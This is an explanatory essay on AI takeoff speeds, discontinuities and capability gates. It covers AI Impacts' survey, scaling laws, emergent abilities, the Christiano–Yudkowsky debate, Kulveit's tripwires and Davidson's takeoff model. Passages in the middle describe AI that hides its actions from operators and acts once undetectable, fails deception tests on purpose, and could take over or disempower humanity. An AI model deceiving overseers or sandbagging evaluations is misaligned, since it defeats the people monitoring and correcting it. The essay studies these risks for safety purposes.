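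As these examples show, a jump on one measure can disappear on another, but a capability gate has to use the measure that determines the danger. If the danger comes from explosive power per kilogram, steady progress in cost doesn't reduce it. A developer has to ask whether the particular ability that would make a catastrophe possible could jump, even if the general usefulness of its models could improve only gradually.

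### Jumps with visible causes

Some of the ten jumps came from gradual progress that suddenly began to count towards the metric being tracked. The first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ocean liners. But aeroplanes could not fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of improvement in speed entered the transatlantic record all at once.

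Missiles followed a similar pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out very fast to travel a long way. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic had to be far faster than an aeroplane. Grace pointed out that rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, so someone watching them could have predicted the jump.

The same could happen with a dangerous ability that needs several skills at once. A model that is excellent at planning experiments but poor at correcting mistakes might be of little help to someone making a weapon until it corrects mistakes well enough for its plans to be useful. Scores on a test of the whole task would stay near zero and then rise sharply. Testing the skills separately could give warning if the developer had worked out which skills were needed.

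Grace also noticed that jumps tended to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, a developer that has just seen an unexpected jump should stop relying on a safety buffer estimated from the old trend.

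### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years, the survey's cut-off. The first was the rating of the best chess program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Grace found this trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stood out. The 2018 page dates what appears to be the same discontinuity to 2007 and gives its size as just over five years.

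The second was the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. AlexNet, a neural network that won in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was a few years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts had only the 2010 and 2011 contests to define that trend. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, AlexNet would have needed about eleven years of progress in one. The absence of such a jump in a two-year-old contest is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

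The survey did not include Go, the AI case that the two sides disputed most. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players, broke the trend in Go even though it contained few new ideas. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the break. He expected progress in Go to look regular after accounting for the shift from programmers working alone to a large, well-funded team, but admitted that he did not know the history in much detail. AI Impacts had heard a similar claim about AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for several games, but had not investigated it.

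### From past technologies to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treated this share as an upper bound for technology in general, because it had looked for trends that might have jumped. But the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps outside that period and undercounted.

Technology in general may not be the right comparison for AI. Many people expect progress in AI to jump too, so it arguably belongs with the selected trends. But people usually suggested those trends because they knew of a famous invention that seemed to have changed everything, whereas the suspicion about AI rests on theory. Suspicion based on a known invention ought to be more reliable, but it was wrong about penicillin, which produced no discontinuity in deaths from syphilis.

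Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped AI Impacts by independently investigating ship sizes, tried to get around the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without discontinuities in mind. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 percent of the list. Assuming that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, he estimated four in 50, or roughly 10 percent.

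The assumption of a third was a guess, but it had some support. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey found eight technologies that both projects had examined. Sempere had listed seven of them as plausibly having big discontinuities, and the survey had confirmed three. Sempere then raised his estimate for AI to about 30 percent, which is less well supported than the 10 percent. He did so partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He said he was not doing this in a principled way, and other commenters objected that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between model size and performance.

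The survey supports two very different estimates of how likely a jump is. The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, which implies a chance of about 1 percent in any particular decade. But such discontinuities accounted for about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend. The yearly rate will be misleading if AI makes several centuries' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade. A capability threshold is a level of ability rather than a date, and the chance that a technology passes a given level during a large jump is closer to 14 percent than to 1 percent. This too is probably an overestimate, because of the way AI Impacts chose its trends.

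AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* offers a further, though shaky, comparison from economic history. It lists only two exceptions to Christiano's test, and the older one, which coincides with the beginning of agriculture, depends on extrapolation. Before 10,000 BC, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed another $1.8 billion to double. At that rate a doubling takes 45,000 years, well over the 24,000 that the test allows. Kokotajlo, who was responsible for the page, noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind it was temporarily wrong. Even if the result is right, estimates centuries or millennia apart cannot reveal a change that took place within a few years.

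None of this later work can have influenced Christiano's essay, but the 2018 page did change some minds. One reader, apparently Shah, wrote that Grace's post introducing it had "updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", though from a position of ignorance. This is good evidence that AI Impacts influenced safety researchers' beliefs about takeoff, but no one who wrote a responsible scaling policy has made a comparable statement.

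### Jumps too small to count

AI Impacts chose its cut-offs to study whether one group could suddenly get far enough ahead to take over the world. A jump equal to a year or two of progress hardly matters for that question, but it matters a great deal for a capability gate. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

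At Amodei's figure of eightfold annual growth in computation, ten years of progress is about a billionfold increase. A jump of two years' progress would be roughly equivalent to a 64-fold increase in computation, or three of Anthropic's testing intervals at once. The survey would not have recorded a jump of that size, but if it began just below the warning sign, it could carry a model well past the threshold between one test and the next.

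The two AI trends look less reassuring on this scale. If a dangerous ability got four years ahead of its trend, as chess programs did, the jump would equal six fourfold increases in computation. This is only an illustration, because years of progress in chess do not convert neatly into computation. Still, a jump that AI Impacts reasonably treated as part of a smooth trend could be large enough to get past a gate.

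A commenter on Sempere's estimate imagined that the United States had secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Although the project would have cost 10,000 times as much, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead, because the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing so quickly. The commenter meant this as evidence that a large discontinuity in AI was unlikely. It is also evidence that the survey's method would overlook some advances in AI that take everyone by surprise, because they would not be large discontinuities by AI Impacts' definition.

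A jump past the threshold would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The next test might detect the new ability before the developer released the model, and the developer could then keep it out of use. But the weights would already exist, and the developer might not yet be able to protect them from theft. The survey does not establish how often jumps of this size occur, because the researchers did not count them. Many of their records were also too sparse to show them. They had chess ratings only for the end of each year, and figures for book production only every fifty or a hundred years. Grace listed the distribution of smaller steps among the open questions.

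## Whether gradual growth can be seen in advance (2020–2022)

Language models provide much better evidence of small jumps than the historical records that AI Impacts used. A developer can train dozens that differ only in size, give them the same test and look for jumps between one size and the next. By 2020 researchers were doing this on a large scale. Their results were relevant to whether the people running a model can see the growth as it happens and act on it, which matters more for oversight than whether progress is gradual.

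### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.3.

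Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They found that, given enough data and training, the loss followed a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *N*c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whatever the model's initial size. A similar law holds for training computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Quadrupling the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 7 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. The computation law held over eight orders of magnitude, and changing the network's shape had little effect on the loss.

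This was strong evidence that at least one measure of AI progress is continuous in training effort. It came two years after Christiano's essay, so it cannot have been a reason for his forecast, but he knew about the work. Kaplan and colleagues thank him, along with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and several others, for discussions and feedback on drafts. The research team also connects the scaling laws to the later policies, because five of its ten members, including Amodei, had moved to Anthropic by 2022.

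The law cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict human language perfectly, so the loss must level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of computation, or roughly 10^24 operations, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version with a floor, *L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *AC*^(−α), where *C* is the amount of computation and *L*∞ is the loss that more computation cannot remove. It treats the law as a local description of the data, since the slope can differ between sets of experiments.

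A smooth loss curve also gives little information about what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that when the loss is near its floor, even a small further decrease might bring a significant improvement in ability. They compared the loss to total economic output, which grows smoothly without showing which technologies drive the growth. Similarly, they wrote, smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

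### Abrupt changes in particular abilities

Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic gave examples of such changes in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that a model's overall performance is predictable but its particular abilities are not, and compared this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than for a season. Any one task makes up a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

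Their clearest example was arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion version 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25 percent. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, but the 280-billion version scored 60 percent. Among Google models that wrote computer programs, the share of correct programs hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the size roughly doubled.

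Ganguli and colleagues also showed that an ability can grow gradually without anyone noticing. They asked language models to predict which defendants in Florida would reoffend, using descriptions from a public dataset. They chose this task partly because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63 percent for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. This was close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a commercial program for scoring defendants' risk. When the descriptions included race, the largest model was also more biased than COMPAS by one measure. It was 2.2 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

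This ability could go undetected even without a sudden jump, because nobody had a reason to test for it. A capability gate can miss dangers in the same way, since it covers only those its designers thought of. Ganguli and colleagues recommended more systematic attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release, and better tools for finding unknown abilities.

They were less sure how common abrupt changes are. In their experience, such changes occurred in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". They called for a systematic study of how often and why the jumps happen, and whether any leading indicators precede them. Warning-sign evaluations are leading indicators of this kind, and Anthropic adopted a policy that relied on them nineteen months after its researchers asked whether such indicators exist.

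### Emergence and the choice of measure

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described abilities like these as "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford objected in 2023 that the abruptness often comes from how researchers score the test. For example, marking a sum right or wrong gives no credit to a model that gets all but one digit right.

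GPT-3's arithmetic scores illustrate how much this can matter. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*³. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent for whole answers then correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent for single digits. On this simplified picture, the smaller models were already better than chance at single digits, and improving, when their whole-answer scores were still close to zero.

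This makes abrupt changes easier to forecast but no less dangerous. A laboratory protocol of twenty steps may require every step to be right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete the protocol about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it would succeed 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. The model's usefulness to a weapon-maker could therefore rise sharply even if its skill at each step improved smoothly. A developer could get earlier warning by scoring the steps separately, but would need to know in advance which steps to score.

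### Smooth only in hindsight

Yudkowsky had already pressed Christiano on this difficulty in September 2021. His example of the first nuclear pile suggests he would grant that people could always find a gradual precursor afterwards, but not that it would have warned anyone who was watching a different variable at the time.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the objection with an AI whose intelligence triples every year on a scale nobody has discovered yet. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a better benchmark score, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Once researchers find the right scale, they can see that the rate of progress was the same in both years.

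Yudkowsky had a further objection, which applies even if overseers have the right scale. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagined an AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators, and a later one that could hide everything. The earlier AI would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to be caught, but the later one would act. The ability to deceive could grow continuously while the behaviour operators see changes all at once. Yudkowsky also thought operators might misread the early signs. If an AI with a partial understanding of its situation began to avoid things its operators disliked, they would probably congratulate themselves on how well it was behaving.

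Christiano replied by proposing things to measure. One was how fast the computation needed for a given task falls as technology improves. Others were how quickly the quality of the output improves, or how quickly revenue rises, when spending is held fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first would be a "cool thing to measure" but saw no reason to believe it was relevant to anything important. When Christiano asked whether people could at least compare the rate of AI progress between one year and the next, Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

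A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky tested the point on the game of Go, discussing with Cotra whether DeepMind's programs had broken the trend. Christiano measured progress in stones, a unit based on the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one, and estimated that DeepMind's best program was about five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen, in retrospect, a "hindsightful metric" that made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before DeepMind's success.

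He then repeated the calculation with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind reported that its best program was 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years. It took about five, which put it eleven years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and probably inflated ratings, he revised the lead to about ten years and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". The revised figure put Go at AI Impacts' cut-off for a discontinuity.

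Christiano therefore answered the charge of hindsight, but his position on the size of the jump became weaker. He still attributed the jump to DeepMind's sudden investment in a neglected game, and pointed out that deep learning as a whole was already attracting a lot of money.

### What they could and could not bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming past events as victories for his view without saying what that view predicted. Christiano wanted to settle the matter with bets. They discussed several but didn't agree on terms for any of them.

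One possibility was the income from Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that", since neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would surprise him. They considered betting on whether the income would rise smoothly or in jumps, but could not decide how to quantify this. Slow adoption by programmers could smooth out the income even if the technology improved in jumps, and competition could hold income down even if the technology became much more valuable. Christiano added that the size of the jumps would depend partly on arbitrary decisions about when to release a new version.

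They came closer on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted this, and said that if AI clearly caused such growth, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. But Christiano pointed out that "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky could win a bet only if a catastrophe came before the growth, so there was no date by which he could collect.

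Christiano also asked whether scaling curves, such as loss against model size, would look different when a model acquired what Yudkowsky called the core of generality. This was the closest they came to discussing whether a developer could detect the change. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive technology might start with no big improvement on existing tasks but do much better on others that few people were paying attention to. If he is right, a developer could miss the change even while tracking every established benchmark.

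Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find where they differed. Both accepted that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years without human help would come before one that could do so in two hours. Christiano thought the slower one would come years earlier. He guessed that the time required might halve each year, which would put about thirteen years between the two. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be shorter than the two years the slower AI needed. They therefore disagreed about how steeply AI capabilities would rise, and a steep enough rise is no better for an overseer than a sudden jump.

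### Stopping partway

Other researchers were already discussing how a developer could use a trend. In a forum thread in 2020, a commenter worried that somebody would find a method that scaled unusually well, and that a company like OpenAI would then run it with 100 or 10,000 times as much computation, "just to see what happens". Rohin Shah replied that a 10,000-fold increase would be unprecedented, and asked why the company would not try a 100-fold increase first to make sure everything worked. With a hundredth of the computation, the trial would add only 1 percent to the cost.

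This is a good argument that commercial caution would produce intermediate systems. But the trial would still leave a further hundredfold increase untested, and much could change over that range. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from almost zero to 80 percent with about thirty times as many parameters. Smaller steps between training runs cost more. If each run is *r* times as large as the one before, all the earlier runs together add about 1/(*r* − 1) to the cost of the last, which is 11 percent for tenfold steps and 33 percent for fourfold steps. A developer can avoid most of this expense by pausing a single large run to test the unfinished model.

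The commenter then asked what would happen if a company tripped an alarm for dangerous behaviour partway through scaling up. Shah said that, ideally, the company would already have fixed the problem. Otherwise he expected it to turn the system off and investigate, because it would remember how another company had lost a billion dollars to an AI that embezzled money. Shah described testing, an alarm and a halt three years before the first responsible scaling policy. But he relied on companies learning from earlier accidents, whereas such a policy commits a company in advance.

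In the same thread, Kokotajlo saw a danger in this confidence and imagined a company with a much larger model than any before it. Critics warn that the model might already be deceiving people and might be able to take over the world. The company answers that discontinuities are unlikely and that there have been no warning shots, so any problem will be mild, and it goes ahead. Shah thought this scenario quite likely, though he expected the company to rely more on scaling laws or past trends than on a belief in slow takeoff. He said he would probably make a similar argument himself about the risk of a takeover, but would not use it to rule out deception. When Kokotajlo objected that no known scaling law covered such abilities, Shah explained that he meant an informal judgment about how much difference earlier tenfold increases had made.

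A belief in gradual progress can therefore justify either watching closely, because early signs will appear, or going ahead without much checking, because the next model will be only a little more dangerous than the last.

### Kulveit's tripwires

The post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* argues that a slow takeoff would reveal many alignment problems in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, while in a fast takeoff the danger would never look much more obvious than it already did. In 2022 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, described how overseers might exploit the weaker systems.

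Kulveit began with two graphs that look the same from a distance. One is a step, with nothing between the bottom and the top, and the other is very steep but continuous. He thought many disagreements about AI safety came from different intuitions about which graph describes AI. People who expect a step tend to see a system as either too weak to be dangerous or strong enough to kill everyone, and as either bad at deception or too good at it to be caught. On this view, evidence and safety methods from one side of the step are of little use on the other. Kulveit also noticed that people who assume a jump in one variable often assume one in the others, although AI could become more powerful gradually and more general suddenly, or the reverse.

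He doubted that evidence would settle the matter soon. He suspected that the intuitions came from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science in a particular way, so clever people on either side could reinterpret almost any single observation to fit their view. His example was how little Christiano and Yudkowsky had changed each other's minds between 2018 and 2021.

If progress is continuous, there will be intermediate systems, including fairly powerful ones that still make bad plans and deceptive ones that are bad at deception. This eases two of the main difficulties in AI safety: people may have to succeed on the first try, and they may have to control something far more intelligent than themselves. They could practise on the intermediate systems, and perhaps use each generation to help make the next one safe.

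Kulveit gives the example of a large model in training. Its overseers measure its performance on ordinary tasks and constantly check it against "tripwires", which are tasks that test for deception. If progress is continuous, the model cannot go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. At some point the overseers would have a model with some deceptive tendencies and little skill at hiding them. They could experiment on it and use it to convince people who doubted the danger. They could also "notice the increasing steepness of some critical variables, and slow down, or temporarily halt".

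This is the reasoning behind a capability gate, stated more than a year before Anthropic and ARC Evals published theirs. It lacks several parts of an RSP, including thresholds fixed in advance, a list of protections that would allow training to resume, and a public commitment to stop. There is no evidence that the people who wrote the policies took the idea from Kulveit, but the post does show that at least one researcher had derived a rule for monitoring and halting directly from the assumption of continuity.

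To work, the rule needs a limit on how steep the curve can be, as well as continuity. A commenter on the post suggested Lipschitz continuity, a stronger mathematical condition that sets such a limit. Suppose a dangerous ability can rise by at most *K* points on some test for each doubling of effective compute. If the warning sign is at *w* points and the threshold at *t*, the safety buffer is at least (*t* − *w*)/*K* doublings. Without a limit on *K*, a continuous curve could still cross the whole buffer between two tests. The evidence on abrupt abilities makes such a limit hard to estimate.

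Deception is also especially hard to monitor because, as Yudkowsky argued, a model that understands it is being tested may fail the tripwire tasks on purpose. Kulveit's scheme depends on catching deception while the model is still too clumsy to do this. He did not claim that continuity would make AI safe. He thought that even if people aligned each system almost perfectly, they might end up powerless in a world they no longer understood. He also acknowledged that language models had shown jumps during training, but noted that a jump like AlphaGo's looks much less abrupt when plotted against learning effort instead of calendar time.

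### Anthropic's answer on abrupt changes

In 2023, some months before its first responsible scaling policy, Anthropic explained its approach to safety in *Core Views on AI Safety*. A reader asked how seriously the company took the possibility that dangerous abilities, particularly deception, would jump suddenly at some level of intelligence, and whether experiments on even slightly weaker models might fail to reveal that the jump was coming.

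Anthropic replied that abrupt changes in safety properties were "very possible", and referred the reader to the work by Ganguli and colleagues. It nevertheless tended to "expect a bit of continuity", because even the abrupt changes researchers had observed between models of different sizes usually took place over increases in computation of about ten times or more. This reply is the most direct evidence of what Anthropic believed about continuity shortly before it wrote its policy. The reason it gave came from experiments on language models, not from Christiano's forecast or the history of technology.

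If a change takes a tenfold increase in computation, a developer that tests after every fourfold increase will run at least one test while the change is under way. GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic fits this pattern. Its developers trained every version on the same amount of text, so computation rose roughly in proportion to size. A test at four times the computation of the 13-billion-parameter version would have come well before the 175-billion-parameter version. The improvement in Google's programming models took only a doubling, so it could have happened entirely between two tests.

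Anthropic mentioned its own exception, induction heads, which can form quite quickly during a single training run. These small mechanisms let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The company said it would not claim to know with any confidence that changes would be gradual, and would not take extremely abrupt ones "off the table".

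## Compute-centric models of takeoff (2020–2023)

Anthropic measured progress by training computation rather than by time when it observed that abrupt changes usually took at least a tenfold increase in computation. Forecasters at Open Philanthropy had done the same since 2020, when Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy and how soon somebody could afford that much. In January 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to estimate how long takeoff would last.

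### Biological anchors

Cotra's report, *Biological anchors*, starts by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. The estimate assumes that AI algorithms stopped improving in 2020 and that people then spent several years trying to train such a system. Nobody knew the number, so Cotra combined trends in machine learning with comparisons from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning, or the computation in the whole of evolution.

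The answers differed enormously, partly because some skills give feedback much more slowly than others. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but a model learning to run a project might have to work for a month before anyone could judge the result. If each round of feedback takes a month of work instead of ten seconds, training takes about 260,000 times as much computation.

Cotra's median estimate of the training requirement was about 10^35 operations, some 30 billion times the roughly 3 × 10^24 used in the largest known training run as of mid-2022. Better algorithms keep reducing the requirement, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets keep increasing the size of training runs. Cotra projected these trends to estimate when the largest training run would meet the requirement. In a comparison that Open Philanthropy published with Davidson's work, her method gave a median date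 of 2053 for AGI.

This is a forecast of when AI will reach one level of ability. To estimate how long takeoff would last, Davidson had to add a lower level and work out how quickly developers would get from there to the higher one.

### Effective compute

Cotra had measured training runs by the number of operations they would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Davidson called this quantity effective compute:

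effective compute = software × physical compute

"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms, which is 1 in 2020 by definition. If a later algorithm needs only a tenth as many operations to train an equally capable model, its software level is 10. Physical compute is the money spent multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys, so for the largest training run

*E* = *S* × *H* × *D*

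where *S* is software, *H* is operations per dollar and *D* is dollars. Because the three terms multiply, their continuous growth rates add:

*g*(*E*) = *g*(*S*) + *g*(*H*) + *g*(*D*)

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which software and hardware each grow at 40 percent a year and spending at 30 percent. Effective compute then grows at 110 percent a year and takes about thirteen years to increase a millionfold.

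By 2020, OpenAI had found that the computation needed for a fixed result on one image-recognition task was halving every 16 months as algorithms improved. Anthropic's use of effective compute in its first policy therefore doesn't show that it took the idea from Open Philanthropy.

### The distance from 20 to 100 percent

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are those that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so they include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone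 who does the task.

The 20 percent starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5 percent, and that AI might already have transformed the economy by 50 percent. AI at the 20 percent level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Language models were one piece of evidence for a large gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and after trying both, he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about 90,000 times as much compute. AI also seems much better suited to some tasks than others,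 which could let it automate a fifth of the economy long before the rest.

Brain size suggested a smaller gap. A brain 10 percent larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which Davidson thought was enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times larger takes roughly 100 times as much computation. It is also hard to automate a fifth of somebody's job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can usefully do part of a job may not be much weaker than AI that can do all of it.

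In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected to how Davidson combined this evidence. The reviewer argued that the comparisons based on brain size set only a minimum, because they treat intelligence as a single scale, whereas a task that is easy for people can be very hard for AI. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least a hundredfold and another that it is at least 10,000-fold, then the gap is at least 10,000-fold, and the two figures should not be averaged. The objection is strong and suggests a larger gap and a slower takeoff than Davidson's central estimate.

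### How the growth model works

Davidson then estimated how fast developers would cross this gap. He expected investment to accelerate once governments and companies "wake up" to what AI is worth, which he assumed would happen when AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. He estimated how fast people could expand chip production and research if they tried very hard, using comparisons such as the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. He described the resulting figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". They implied that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross.

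To predict how research spending would turn into progress, he used a standard model from growth economics:

*A* = *c* × *Q*^*r*

Here *A* is the quality of software or hardware, *Q* is all the research effort so far, *c* is a constant, and *r* is the number of times quality doubles whenever *Q* doubles. For graphics chips, operations per dollar had grown at about 28 percent a year and total research effort at 5.4 percent, which makes *r* about 5.2. For software, Davidson used 1.25, based on much weaker data. The equation accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, because each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, or about 14 percent more for hardware and 74 percent more for software.

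As AI improves, it does some of this research itself. In the simplest version of the model, the research effort going into software in a given year is

*I* = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*

where *L* is human labour, *C* is the effective compute devoted to running AI researchers, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over. At *f* = 0 only people matter, and at *f* = 1 only AI does. The growth rate of research effort is (1−*f*) × *g*(*L*) + *f* × *g*(*C*). If human labour grows at 25 percent a year and effective compute at 100 percent, AI contributes more to this growth than people do by the time it performs a quarter of the tasks, adding 25 percentage points to their 19. Hardware research has an extra term for laboratories and equipment, which AI cannot replace just by thinking.

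This version makes AI too helpful, because people who are slow at the remaining tasks can hold up everything else. The full model therefore uses a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For tasks of equal importance, it has the form

*Y* = (average of *x*ᵢ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *Y* is output, *x*ᵢ is the work devoted to task *i*, and *ρ* sets how far plenty of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. As *ρ* approaches zero, the function approaches the simpler equation. The more negative it is, the worse the bottlenecks. Davidson's best guess was −0.5.

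If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. Output then doubles if AI only keeps pace with them. With unlimited AI, output rises eightfold and no further, because it is limited by the tasks people still do. When AI does a fifth of the tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1.25 and about 2. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three functions of this type, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research.

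A computer then simulates the process in small steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, works out how many tasks AI can do, and uses that to update output and research. Better software makes the next training run more effective, so AI can do more tasks. It also lets more copies of the AI run on the same chips. Better hardware has both effects, but more slowly, because factories must first make the new chips. Higher output also provides more money for training.

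In the simulations, this feedback made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. Davidson found that a much simpler calculation gives the same figure. Let *x* be the fraction of tasks that people still do, and suppose it falls at a constant speed of 1 without help from AI and at a speed of 1/*x* with it. Going from 0.8 to zero then takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help and 0.8²/2, or 0.32, with it.

### Three years, and then less than one

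Davidson's best guesses for all the inputs gave a takeoff of about five years. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff was shorter than five years because the simulations discarded inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, which favoured smaller gaps, and because they allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the public website the group built for people to try their own inputs.

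The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming that AI can automate all cognitive tasks before 2100.

| | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Simulations in which AGI is easier to train | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider than that of the first set of simulations because he allowed for sudden jumps, which the model leaves out, and for practical delays in building and using AI.

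Davidson expected progress after AGI to be faster still. His best guess was that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task, would follow within a year. Training a model takes so much more computation than running it that whoever trained the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. If the next doubling of software quality needed 4 million years of human research, a hundred times as much as in the early 2020s, a hundred million AI researchers as productive as people could finish it in about two weeks by dividing up the work perfectly. In practice, they might have to wait for experiments or months-long training runs. Davidson still thought it about 65 percent likely that software would improve faster and faster for a while, even without new hardware.

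These figures describe AI's capabilities rather than its permitted use. Davidson expected safe AI to take about ten years to spread from a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. AI that its developers had failed to make safe might not be slowed by these constraints. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity while still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. Kokotajlo had similarly argued against judging takeoff by world output.

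### The inputs that matter most

The most important input is the computation needed to train AGI, followed by the size of the gap. If AGI needs only a thousand times as much effective compute as existing models, the gap cannot be more than a thousandfold. Developers would also be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so they could cross much of the gap by buying more. The next most important inputs are how much research slows down when many people do it at once and the value of *r* for software.

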